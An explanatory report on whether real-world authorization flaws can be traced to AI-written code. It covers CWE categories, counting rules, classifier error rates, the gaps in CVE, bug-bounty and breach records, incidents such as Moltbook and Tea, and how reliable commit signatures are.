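# Attributing real-world authorization vulnerabilities to AI-generated code

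## Authorization flaws, AI-written code and what attribution means

Authorization is the check that a user may perform a given action on a given piece of data. It differs from authentication, which establishes who the user is. If a web application authenticates its users properly but skips authorization, anyone with an account may be able to read or change other users' data. OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation, ranks such flaws first among web application risks, under the name "broken access control".

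AI systems now write much of the code in which these flaws can occur. Some suggest a line or two while a programmer types, and others build a whole site from a written request. By early 2026, Lovable, a hosted service that builds whole applications, had reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Attributing a flaw in a running application means trying to find out whether a person or an AI system wrote the code responsible. Attribution covers several questions, and evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to the others.

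### A handler with one line missing

Consider a small web application that stores invoices. A handler (the piece of code that answers one kind of request) returns an invoice when the browser sends its number:

```python
def get_invoice(request, number):
    user = require_login(request)
    invoice = db.find_invoice(number)
    return invoice
```

Alice owns invoice 1041 and Bob owns invoice 1042. Alice logs in, opens her list of invoices, clicks on 1041 and sees it. Then she changes the number in the address bar to 1042 and sees Bob's. The fix adds one line just before the last:

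```python
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id: return forbidden()
```

The example adapts one in *CWE-639*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The American non-profit MITRE maintains the CWE, which is the standard list of software weakness types. In MITRE's version, the programmer has guarded against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field, and the page offers each user only their own invoice numbers. However, the programmer wrongly assumed that users could request only the invoices listed on the page.

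The faulty handler would pass most of the tests a developer is likely to write, because Alice can open her invoice and a visitor who has not logged in cannot. It would fail only a test that expects Alice to be refused invoice 1042, and a developer who had thought of that test would probably have written the check as well. Deng and colleagues often found this pattern when they audited 200 "vibe-coded" applications, which people made mainly by describing what they wanted to an AI agent. They attributed 658 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found (55.5%) to what they call hidden security rules, which are requirements that safe code must meet but that nobody wrote into the request. Such rules often have no effect on what the user sees, so nobody notices when one is missing. The figure also includes other lapses, such as storing passwords without hashing them.

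The flaw is an omission, which makes attribution awkward from the start. The fix alters no existing line, because none of the existing lines is wrong. The same four lines would be perfectly good code in an application whose records were all public. For the same reason automated tools struggle with the flaw. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization, rates automated analysis of source code as having "limited" effectiveness, partly because some functions are meant to be open to every user and a tool that looks for absent checks will raise false alarms about them. (Oddly, MITRE rates the same technique "high" for CWE-639. A tool can indeed follow the invoice number from the browser to the database query. Whether the application's rules required an ownership check at that point is harder to read off the code.)

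### Forms of the flaw and their CWE numbers

The simplest authorization flaw is a missing check, CWE-862. In one of MITRE's examples, a bulletin board asks for a password and then displays any private message whose number the user supplies, even if it was addressed to someone else. MITRE warns that checking roles would not necessarily help, because a rule about what "customers" may do does not protect one customer from another.

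A program can also perform a check but get it wrong, which is called incorrect authorization. MITRE's *CWE-863* gives the example of a medical records page that reads the user's role from a cookie. Users control their own cookies, so an attacker can set the role to "Reader". The invoice handler would have the same flaw if it compared the invoice's owner with a user number the browser sent instead of with the logged-in user.

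In some applications the browser queries the database directly, so there is no handler in which to put a check. Protection then depends on row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. For the invoices, the rule would let a user read a row only if the owner column held that user's number. The absence of any such rule most closely matches CWE-862, which covers reading from an unrestricted data store, while a rule that exists but admits too many people fits CWE-863 better. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757 (a CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability), in which insufficient row-level security in the databases behind Lovable-generated sites let attackers read users' data without logging in.

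Two analysts could reasonably give Alice's discovery different CWE numbers. The invoice example contains no ownership check, yet MITRE files CWE-639 under CWE-863, the entry for checks that exist but fail, while the nearly identical bulletin board example is under CWE-862. Anyone who counts authorization flaws by searching for CWE-862 alone will therefore miss some. Practitioners also use other names, chiefly "insecure direct object reference" (IDOR) and "broken object level authorization" (BOLA), and MITRE says it still needs to work out how the two relate. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* groups the weaknesses under OWASP's broader label, broken access control, but analysts must not assign that category's number to an actual vulnerability.

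### What "AI-generated" can mean

The lightest form of AI assistance is the accepted completion, where the tool proposes the next few lines and the programmer keeps them. A coding agent edits files, runs tests and records its work as commits, which are saved changes to the code repository. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agent commits and identified them by signatures, such as a co-author line that names the tool. A commit full of accepted completions but without a signature falls into the paper's "Human" group, and the paper states that this label does not rule out AI assistance.

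Deng and colleagues wanted whole applications, and their definition is much stricter. An AI tool must have made the repository's first commit, and AI must have written at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the lines. They began with repositories that held traces of Lovable or of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Of the 38,078 that passed their filters for size and documentation, only 9,041 met the definition. A looser definition would have included many of the other 29,000 or so.

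Later editing blurs the categories even more. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests (proposed sets of commits that a project's maintainers may merge) in which 45.1% of the merged ones underwent further changes. Researchers have to choose whether to count a line as AI-written when an agent wrote it and a person then altered it, since there is no natural answer.

An invented repository for the invoice application shows why the choice matters. It has 40 commits and 4,000 lines. A person made the first commit. In total, a coding agent made 24 commits, people made 10 in which they accepted completions, and people wrote the other six without AI. AI tools originally produced 2,800 of the lines, and people have since edited 800 of those.

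| Definition of "AI-generated" | Result for this repository |
|---|---|
| Commits with any AI-written text | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Commits by a coding agent | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Lines that an AI tool first wrote, edited or not | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) |
| Lines that an AI tool wrote and nobody has edited | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) |
| Whole application built by AI, on the rule of Deng and colleagues | No |

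Suppose the agent wrote the invoice handler and a developer later renamed a variable in its query line. How the same flaw is classified then depends on the counting rule. If all code the agent committed counts as AI-written, the flaw is in AI-written code. If only unedited lines count, the query line counts as human-written. If only whole applications count, the flaw belongs to an application that is not AI-built, so it is excluded from the AI total.

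### Authorship, cause and comparison

Even with a settled definition, "did AI cause this?" combines three questions: whether an AI system wrote the lines, whether those lines caused the flaw, and whether AI-written code has more such flaws than comparable human-written code.

Determining whether AI wrote a piece of code requires a record from the time of writing, such as a tool's log or a signature, or, failing that, an inference from the code's style. Without such a record, even the people involved may disagree about who wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent signature on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their endorsements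 don't establish who wrote the code.

Determining what caused a flaw requires the history of the code around it. An agent may have written the invoice handler without the check, or removed a check that a person had written. The cause is harder to assign when someone adapts a single-user program for many users, which MITRE notes can introduce authorization weaknesses. If a person wrote the handler for private use, when it needed no ownership check, and an agent added user accounts a year later, the agent's commit made the handler vulnerable even though the person wrote every line of it. Deng and colleagues found a similar real case, in which an agent added a key check for a new group of handlers and left 11 older ones unprotected.

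Responsibility can also lie with whoever instructed the agent. In nine of their 1,186 vulnerabilities, the agent had followed an unsafe written instruction, though they could see this only where the instruction had survived in the repository. In a replay experiment, they took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. With a short, plain request, the flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). When the request added that the code should be ready for production, it came back in 23 of 210 (11.0%). The flaws were of many kinds, so these figures are not specific to authorization, but they suggest that the wording of a request can substantially affect whether AI-written code contains a flaw.

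A collection of AI-caused flaws cannot show whether AI tools produce such flaws more often than people do. That comparison also needs human-written programs that do similar work and have been searched equally hard. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited, and they list OWASP's corresponding figure of 3.74% for reference only. Dividing one figure by the other would be wrong because they come from different kinds of software and different methods of detection. A fair test would collect handlers that fetch private records by number from similar applications, some written by people and some by AI systems, and have auditors who did not know the authorship look for missing ownership checks. Dividing the AI rate by the human rate would then give a rate ratio. If AI tools wrote 60% of such handlers and also 60% of the flawed ones, the ratio would be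 one, meaning equal flaw rates, even though every attribution to AI was correct.

### Error rates, counts and lower bounds

Any method that sorts code into AI-written and human-written makes mistakes, and four quantities describe them. The invented counts below show the results of a classifier applied to 10,000 commits, 600 of them written by AI systems.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
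| Flagged as AI | 420 | 940 | 1,360 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 8,460 | 8,640 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of AI-written items in the population, here 600 of 10,000, or 6%. Recall is the share of AI-written items that the method flags, here 420 of 600, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written items that it flags, here 940 of 9,400, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-written, here 420 of 1,360, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong even though the method clears 90% of human-written items.

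Precision is low because few commits are AI-written. On 5,000 AI-written and 5,000 human-written commits, the same classifier would flag 3,500 of the former and 500 of the latter, for a precision of 87.5%. A method tested on a balanced sample can therefore look far better than it will in use. Horikawa and colleagues saw this with real commits. Their detectors ranked a random agent commit above a random human commit up to 86% of the time, but at the observed agent share of 5.9% their precision reached at most 33%.

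The table also shows that the classifier flagged 13.6% of the commits when the true share was 6%, so a count of flagged items is not an estimate of prevalence. Researchers can correct for the excess if they know the classifier's recall and false positive rate.

Signatures mostly undercount agents' work, because developers can remove them or switch them off. Suppose that researchers examine 200 flawed invoice handlers and find an agent's signature on the commits that introduced 30 of the flaws. If the signatures are truthful and the researchers have found the right commits, agents introduced at least 30 of these 200 flaws, or 15%. The classifier's 1,360 flags don't give a lower bound, because they include human work.

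A rate of flawed code needs all the AI-written handlers in the denominator, including the sound ones that never appear in vulnerability reports, so neither the 30 nor the 15% is a rate. If there were 1,000 signed handlers and 30 had the flaw, the rate among signed handlers would be 3%. That figure is not a lower bound for AI-written handlers in general, because unsigned work is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on whether developers who remove signatures are more careful than those who leave them in. Unsigned AI work is also counted as human. In AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that Horikawa and colleagues drew on, 5.0% of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human contained explicit agent identifiers. Such mixing tends to blur any difference between the two groups.

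## What CVE records, bug-bounty reports and breach notices leave out

Anyone counting AI-written authorization flaws would probably start with public ones, which are usually found in CVE records, bug-bounty reports and breach notices. People write these documents to get a flaw fixed or to warn those affected, and neither purpose requires them to find out who wrote the code.

### What a CVE record contains

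The CVE Program, which catalogs publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, authorizes other organizations to assign CVE numbers and write the records. These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include software suppliers, researchers, bug-bounty companies and national response teams. They work under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules distinguish what a CNA must do from what it should do, and the "should" rules are important for hosted applications.

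Suppose the invoice application were a product that many companies installed on their own servers, and that its maker published a record of the flaw Alice found. The record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Status under the rules | Entry for the invoice flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Required | The invoice application, versions before 1.4 |
| Fixed version | Recommended | 1.4 |
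| Type or cause | Required | CWE-639 |
| Description | Required | A logged-in user can read other users' invoices by changing the invoice number |
| Public reference | At least one required | The maker's advisory (its published notice of the flaw) |
| Hosted-service tag | Required if the product exists only as a hosted service | None |
| Credits | Optional | Alice, finder |

A CVE record has no field for who wrote the vulnerable code. Its "type or cause" entry gives the kind of weakness, and a missing ownership check gets the same CWE number whether a programmer or an AI agent left it out. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format* also allows many optional elements, but none is for how the affected code was written.

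The credits element of a CVE record is the most likely to mislead. It lists those who helped find, report, coordinate or fix the flaw, including tools that helped discover it. An AI system's name in the credits is therefore a sign that AI found the flaw. A researcher who searched CVE records for the names of AI products would find many flaws that AI discovered, along with flaws in the AI products themselves, and could easily mistake both for flaws in AI-written code.

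A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that knew an AI agent had written the vulnerable code would have no obvious place in the CVE record to say so. Under the CNA rules, the description must not credit people, organizations or tools, and it must leave out anything irrelevant to identifying and describing the vulnerability. Whether authorship counts as irrelevant is debatable, since the rule's examples are inappropriate language and advertising. The CNA could mention authorship in its own advisory, but it isn't required to.

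For attribution, the most useful part of a CVE record is the public reference. If it leads to the commit that fixed the flaw, a researcher can work backwards through the repository to the change that introduced it. The CVE rules require the reference to contain information about the specific vulnerability, but not to link to code, and not every advisory has a known fix. Under version 5.2 of the record format, a CNA can optionally add a standard identifier for the affected software package, which should make the right repository easier to find.

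### When a hosted application gets a number

Other companies installed the invoice application in the example. If it had run only on its owner's servers, the flaw could still have qualified for a CVE number. CNAs may not refuse a number solely because the flaw is in cloud or AI technology, and the tag for products that exist only as hosted services implies that such products are eligible. A CNA should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the area the CNA covers.

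Flaws in most private applications probably never get a CVE record because they are not publicly disclosed. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must not assign a CVE ID to a flaw that nobody expects to make public. If a researcher privately reports a missing authorization check and the owner quietly adds it, there will be no record. CNAs also should not assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an invoicing tool that a company built for its own staff.

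The rules recommend disclosure most clearly when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people other than the supplier need to act. Flaws in plugins for WordPress, the website software, often require others to act, because every site owner has to install the repaired version. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, keeps a list of plugin vulnerabilities that includes CVE-2025-14481, in the search-optimization plugin Yoast SEO. A user with only contributor rights could obtain sensitive information through a post's number, which is much the same flaw as Alice's. The list also has numbered records for missing authorization in a plugin for the content-delivery service bunny.net and in one that logs site activity.

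The owner of a hosted application can repair the only copy, so its users have nothing to install. A leak of private invoices may well count as significant harm, but someone still has to request a CVE number. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, an organization higher in the CVE program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. A determined finder can use this procedure, but has little reason to after persuading the owner to fix the flaw.

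Flaws in row-level security raise a further difficulty because they can come from a setting. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should not treat a well-documented change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorized user made it. Suppose the owner of the invoice application switched off row-level security in a database service that turns it on by default. The vulnerability would then be in the invoice application, which is one company's custom program, and not in the database product.

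Even when hosted applications get a CVE number, the number of records can be a poor guide to how many applications are flawed. CVE-2025-48757 is a single record for weak row-level security in Lovable-generated sites. Semafor reported that two researchers had found 170 such sites that were vulnerable.

### What bug-bounty hunters can see

Companies with bug-bounty programs pay outsiders to report flaws. To find an authorization flaw, the outsider usually opens two accounts, logs in to one, requests something that belongs to the other, and checks the reply. The resulting report contains the address tested, the request, the reply and an explanation of the harm.

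Bug-bounty researchers seldom see the repository unless the program covers open-source software or the company shares its code. A faulty handler that returns another user's invoice sends the same response whether a person or an AI wrote it. An address on an AI app builder's domain might show where someone built the site, but not who wrote the faulty check. The company can search its own commits once it has the report, but it has no particular reason to tell the researcher what it finds, since the researcher is paid only for reporting the flaw. A bounty platform can therefore count its access-control findings by weakness type, but it could count them by code origin only if its customers supplied that information.

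An authorization report can stall before anyone asks who wrote the code, as happened in an April 2026 dispute over Lovable's own platform. A researcher using the name weezerOSINT said that a free account and a few requests were enough to view other users' source code, login credentials and chat history. The researcher had reported this through HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies. According to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*, Lovable said the report went no further there because the visibility of certain data looked like intended behavior. Lovable at first denied a data breach and pointed to its settings for public projects. It later conceded that its earlier communication had been inadequate and that users could reasonably have assumed that only their published applications were visible.

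Authorization reports are unusually easy to close as "intended behavior." No company wants its site to run an attacker's database commands, so a report of SQL injection can be judged on technical grounds alone. But whether one user should be able to read another's chats depends on what the company meant to allow, which the person sorting incoming reports may not know. Reports closed as intended behavior will not appear in a tally of valid findings, even if the company later changes its mind.

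The Lovable case is also unusual because the company publicly dated and described the change responsible. Lovable accidentally reopened access to the chats of public projects while unifying its back-end permissions in February, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "AI mass-produces apps and lays mines in bulk". These details don't establish whether an engineer or an AI system wrote the change, and Lovable's sale of AI-written software is weak evidence that AI wrote its own permission system.

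### What breach notices have to contain

Breach-notification laws mainly concern the people whose data leaked. Under Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell the regulator the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken in response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. California requires notices to its residents to use set headings, including "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved". A company can satisfy either law without identifying the faulty code or its author.

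A statement from Tea, whose app lets women share notes about men they might date, is fairly typical. The company said it noticed the intrusion at 6:44 a.m. on July 25, 2025, and had called in outside experts. It said someone had gained access to a "legacy data storage system" and that the data dated from before February 2024. It also promised free identity protection to those affected. Tea did not say whether a person, an AI system or a contractor's template had set up the storage, and the statement did not need that information to serve its purpose. The only clue to the storage's origin is the February 2024 date, which Tea included for other reasons.

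### Why authorization flaws suffer most

The code of a popular open-source library is public, and thousands of programs may depend on it. When somebody finds a memory error in the library, the maintainers publish an advisory so that those programs' developers will update, and the fix appears as a public commit. A researcher tracing the error's origin can start with these records.

An ownership rule for invoices usually belongs to a single application. The code is in a private repository, the owner has no outside developers to warn, and the only public sign of a fix is that the application now refuses requests for another customer's invoice. As a result, researchers who use commits to trace the origin of flaws work mostly on open-source projects. Many of those projects are libraries and command-line tools without user accounts, so researchers find few authorization flaws in them. Deng and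 colleagues avoided this problem by looking for whole applications in public repositories. However, people who publish their application's code may differ from those who keep it private, particularly if the private application holds real customers' data.

### Three incidents blamed on AI

Because the formal records contain so little, public discussion relies on a few well-known incidents. The evidence linking them to AI-generated code varies in strength. Code history is the strongest, because commits can show which change introduced the flaw and sometimes whether an agent made it. A developer's admission is weaker, because it usually covers the whole application rather than the faulty line. Platform evidence, such as an app builder's domain, shows only where someone built or hosted the application. The weakest basis is conjecture from the type of mistake or from public concerns at the time.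 The published accounts of the Moltbook, Khan and Tea incidents cite no code history.

**Moltbook.** Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January 2026. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed it as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database service, Supabase, is designed to let certain keys be public, provided that row-level security limits what their holders can do. Moltbook had no row-level security rules, so anyone with the key could read private messages and 1.5 million agents' access tokens, which were enough to take over the accounts. Some of the messages contained users' API keys for other services. The closest CWE category is missing authorization.

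Moltbook repaired its database in several rounds. It secured three tables on the evening of January 31, but Wiz then found that visitors could still edit any post on the site, and later found more exposed tables. The last fix came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. One of the researchers had changed the title of a live post as a test, and once the new rules were in place he could no longer change it back. Outsiders often have this kind of evidence of a fix, and it doesn't show who wrote the original code.

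The evidence that AI wrote the code is Schlicht's own statement on X, quoted by Wiz: "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook". He added that he had the vision for the technical architecture and that AI made it a reality. SecurityBrief UK, which words the statement slightly differently, notes that he posted it before Wiz published its findings. This makes it more credible, because he was not trying to shift blame for a scandal. But as an AI entrepreneur with a fashionable product, he had an obvious interest in saying that AI wrote the code. Fortune (2026) reports that Schlicht and his agent coded the site, which may be loose phrasing or may mean that he did more than his statement implies.

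If the statement is accurate, it establishes who wrote Moltbook's code, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the exposure, which Wiz traced to a single Supabase configuration setting. An agent may have created the tables in a script and never enabled the rules, or Schlicht may have set up the database himself in Supabase's control panel without writing any code. He also claimed the architecture as his own, and letting browsers query the database directly is an architectural decision. The script that created the tables, or the agent's log from that day, would probably show which happened. Wiz remarks that today's AI tools do not yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf. That is a reasonable general explanation, but Wiz's researchers did not report seeing it happen here, so attributing the flaw to AI is a plausible inference.

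In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page. The app had more than 100,000 views there, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. It exposed the records of more than 18,000 users, including students and teachers. A visitor could also delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk email without logging in.

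Khan traced the main fault to a reversed condition, which he paraphrased as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". A tester can confirm this by sending the same request with and without a login. The check exists but gives the wrong answer, so the flaw is closer to incorrect authorization (CWE-863) than to the missing check in the invoice handler.

His account of its origin is much more tentative. He wrote that the bug "might have slipped through AI code generation without proper review". The hedge largely disappears in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, which refers to the app's "AI-generated backend code" as an established fact. (The article also describes no malware, whatever its headline.)

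The application was built on Lovable, a platform that generates applications, so AI authorship is likely, though not certain for any given line. Most of the repositories in which Deng and colleagues found traces of AI tools did not meet their definition of an AI-built application. The origin of this particular flaw remains conjecture, because a person could have written the reversed condition or edited it afterwards. The mistake itself doesn't show whether a person or an AI made it, since programmers were getting conditions backwards long before AI tools existed. Lovable's spokesperson said that every project comes with a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to follow its recommendations. Even if Lovable did write the code, who bears responsibility would depend partly on whether a scan flagged the fault and whether the developer ignored it.

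After the Tea app's data breach in July 2025, commentators online blamed vibe coding. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* that the images came from an unprotected storage bucket on Firebase, Google's service for application data. They included about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts, and about 59,000 pictures from posts, comments and messages. The bucket had no rule restricting who could read it, so this is another case of missing authorization.

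According to Tea's statement, the storage already held these images before February 2024, which makes the popular explanation unlikely. Claude Code and the phrase "vibe coding" both appeared in February 2025, so an agent of that generation could not have created the storage.

The dates do not rule out lighter AI assistance, because GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had been on general sale since 2022. The cutoff date also applies to the data, not to its permissions. Somebody could in principle have exposed an old, properly protected store in 2025, although neither Tea nor Willison suggests this. CPO Magazine reports that users' private messages leaked too, more than 1.1 million of them by the news site 404 Media's assessment. Tea's cutoff date describes the image store, so it can't be used to date the system that held the messages. The claim that AI caused the image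 leak is conjecture, and the chronology counts against it.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Lists of "AI incidents" tend to mix these grades of evidence, and some use criteria unrelated to who wrote the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes both Moltbook and Lovable's platform flaw. In *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), the OECD says it included the case because Moltbook's bots are AI systems that generate content and interact, so the case would have qualified even if Schlicht had written all of the site's code himself. In *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), the OECD gives a similar reason, that Lovable is an AI platform that handles AI chat histories and code. These criteria are sensible for a monitor of AI systems, but a count of its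 entries is not a count of flaws in AI-written code. wiwi connects the two cases more loosely, as products of the same boom in AI programming.

Removing the weak cases would improve such a list, but it still wouldn't be a representative sample. Moltbook attracted researchers because it had gone viral, and Khan examined an application that Lovable was promoting. Founders often advertise that they built with AI but rarely announce that people wrote their code. Journalists also have a story about AI when an AI-built site leaks its users' data. They report a leak from a conventionally built site as an ordinary data breach, and nobody records the code's origin.

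Uneven publicity can distort comparisons between AI-built and human-built applications. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applications in each group have a serious authorization flaw. Researchers and reporters publicize 20% of the flawed AI-built applications and 5% of the flawed human-built ones. The public list then has 20 AI-built cases and five human-built ones, a ratio of four to one, although the true rates are equal.

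Now suppose that 400 of the AI-built applications and 100 of the human-built ones had the flaw, and that 5% of the flawed applications in each group were publicized. The list would again have 20 AI cases and five human ones, but this time AI-built applications really would be four times as likely to have the flaw. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the list alone, however carefully they checked each case, because the list has no denominator.

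## AI signatures in commits

Public reports contain little information about who wrote the code, so researchers usually turn to its commit history, where some AI tools leave non-cryptographic signatures. Most are ordinary text that anyone who can make a commit can add, change or delete.

### What a signature looks like

Suppose the owner of the invoice application asks Claude Code to add the missing ownership check. The agent edits the handler and records the change with a message like this (a real one would also include an email address):

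```
Check invoice ownership before returning it

Refuse the request when the logged-in user
does not own the invoice.

Generated with Claude Code
Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

The last line is a co-author line. Programmers used such lines to credit each other long before coding agents existed. The line above it is a message marker, a phrase that identifies the tool. The commit's author field still holds the developer's name, because Claude Code works from the developer's account.

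Other agents commit from their own accounts, so the author field identifies the tool. GitHub's Copilot coding agent commits as `Copilot`, Cognition's Devin as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, and Google's Jules as `google-labs-jules[bot]`. Horikawa and colleagues used these accounts and Cursor's `cursoragent` to identify four of the five agents they studied, and used the co-author line to identify the fifth, Claude Code.

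A project's files can also show signs of AI use. Claude Code keeps project settings in a folder named `.claude`, which shows that someone set the tool up for the project but not which commits it wrote. A developer who copies code from ChatGPT may add a comment next to it, such as "written with ChatGPT". The comment survives changes to the commit history, but it depends on the developer's honesty and diligence, and it may stay in the file long after people have rewritten the code it describes.

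### Defaults, and how signatures get lost

| Tool | Usual mark | Present by default? | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Co-author line | Yes | The user replaces the text |
| Cursor | Co-author line or `cursoragent` account | Yes | The user or an administrator turns the line off |
| Copilot coding agent, Devin, Jules | The agent's own account | Yes | Someone puts the work into a commit of their own |
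| Copilot in the editor VS Code | Co-author line | No, except briefly in spring 2026 | The setting is off, or the developer commits outside the editor |
| ChatGPT and other chat windows | A comment, if any | No | The developer doesn't write one |

The settings for Claude Code and Cursor come from the tools' documentation, which Horikawa and colleagues cite. Claude Code users can replace the attribution with any text, so a search for "Claude" may miss commits that still carry an attribution.

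Signatures can also disappear by accident. Many projects use squash merges, which combine a pull request's commits into a single commit on the main branch. Suppose an agent makes two signed commits to the invoice application and a developer makes a third by hand. If the maintainer writes a new message for the combined commit without the agent's co-author line, the agent's work looks human. Keeping that line credits the agent with the developer's code as well.

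Code copied from a chat window has no AI signature. If a developer pastes an invoice handler into a file and commits it, the commit history looks the same as if the developer had typed it.

### The VS Code default

Microsoft's release notes, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), describe a new setting in its code editor, VS Code, that can credit Copilot as a commit's co-author. The default, `off`, added nothing, so developers had to change the setting for the editor to add the credit. The value `chatAndAgent` credited Copilot when its chat or agent mode had generated code in the commit. The value `all` also covered inline completions, so a developer who accepted one suggested line could get the same mark as one who had an agent write the whole change. The editor added the mark only to commits made from inside VS Code, so commits made from the command line did not get it, whatever the setting.

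In April, Microsoft product manager Courtney Webster submitted a change to VS Code's default setting for crediting Copilot, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. Version 1.118, which Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) dates to April 29, then credited Copilot by default.

It's FOSS reports that the editor also added the line to commits that people had written entirely without Copilot, and even when they had disabled it. Dmitriy Vasyura, who works on VS Code, more or less conceded the fault. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* quotes him as writing that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". He promised to fix it and meanwhile to restore the old default in version 1.119, which came out on May 6, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026). Horikawa and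 colleagues count a changed default in three consecutive releases, including the switch in 1.118 and the reversal in 1.119.

For about a week, and longer among people who were slow to update, a Copilot co-author line on a new commit was poor evidence that Copilot had written anything. A count of these lines could have risen in late April and fallen in May even if nobody had changed how much they used Copilot. The false lines could not add Copilot commits to the data of Horikawa and colleagues, who required Copilot's own account in the author field, but researchers who search for the co-author line could count them as Copilot commits.

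The episode also gave developers a reason to remove accurate signatures. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who feared the line would make them appear to be using an AI tool their company had not approved. A developer who is using an unapproved tool has a stronger reason to delete the line.

### AI work with a human label

AI work can also be mislabeled as human. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that 5% of the pull requests labeled "human" in AIDev name an agent. Developers often run an agent on their own machines and submit the result from their own accounts, so the pull request appears to come from a person even when its text names the agent.

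These cases were easy to find with a text search. An agent-written pull request with no AI signature would have stayed in the human group, so 5% is a minimum.

AIDev can identify Claude Code only by the lines it adds, and all 458 pull requests labeled as Claude Code contain its co-author line. This figure can't be used to estimate how often users remove the line, because a pull request without it could not have received the label. Cursor's `cursoragent` identity appears in 92.5% of the pull requests that AIDev assigns to Cursor, so a search for that identity alone would miss the other 7.5%.

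The choice of signatures also affects which tools make up most of a study's data. OpenAI's agent, Codex, opened 21,793 of the 33,580 agent pull requests in Ghaleb's data (64.9%). AIDev had identified Codex through its connection to GitHub rather than through any text. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their agent group because their rules could not identify its commits, so some of those commits may be in their "human" group. Claude Code made 141,034 of their 169,761 agent commits (83%) but opened only 1.4% of the agent pull requests in Ghaleb's data. One dataset counts commits and the other pull requests, and the true mix of tools may also have differed between them. Even so, a finding about "AI-written code" would mostly concern Codex in Ghaleb's data and Claude Code in Horikawa and colleagues' data.

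The distortion in a comparison depends on the amount of hidden AI work. Suppose AI systems omit the ownership check in 4% of the invoice handlers they write and people omit it in 2%, so the true ratio is two.

| Share of the "human" group that AI really wrote | Apparent human rate | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2.8% | 1.4 |

A 5% error would hardly matter, but no text search can find unsigned AI work. The amount of that work is unknown, and missing it might affect the results considerably.

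### Files that credit an AI tool

Some researchers have nevertheless used these marks to collect AI-written code and look for flaws in it. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) relied on comments. In February 2024 they searched public GitHub files for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". Each phrase combined one of six linking words with the name of ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Tabnine or Amazon CodeWhisperer.

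The search returned 82,413 files. Removing duplicates, documentation, unsupported languages and very short files left 10,387, of which 7,703 were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The phrase appeared outside a comment in 586 of those, including 280 where the word "from" was part of an import statement. Removing these 586 left 7,117 files, fewer than one in ten of the original results.

A comment doesn't show where the AI-written part ends. Schreiber and Tippe assumed that it began at the comment, and the median distance from the comment to the first security-relevant finding was 43 lines. A person could easily have written some of the code in between, or the faulty line itself. A comment such as "Summarize the email using ChatGPT" may also mean that the program calls ChatGPT, not necessarily that ChatGPT wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe checked a sample of their search results by hand but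 give no error rate for that check.

They also acknowledge that developers who write such comments may be unusual, perhaps students or less experienced programmers. The searches also predate the coding agents whose signatures dominate recent data. ChatGPT accounted for 91.5% of the 10,387 files, so the study mostly describes code people copied from a chat window in 2023 and early 2024.

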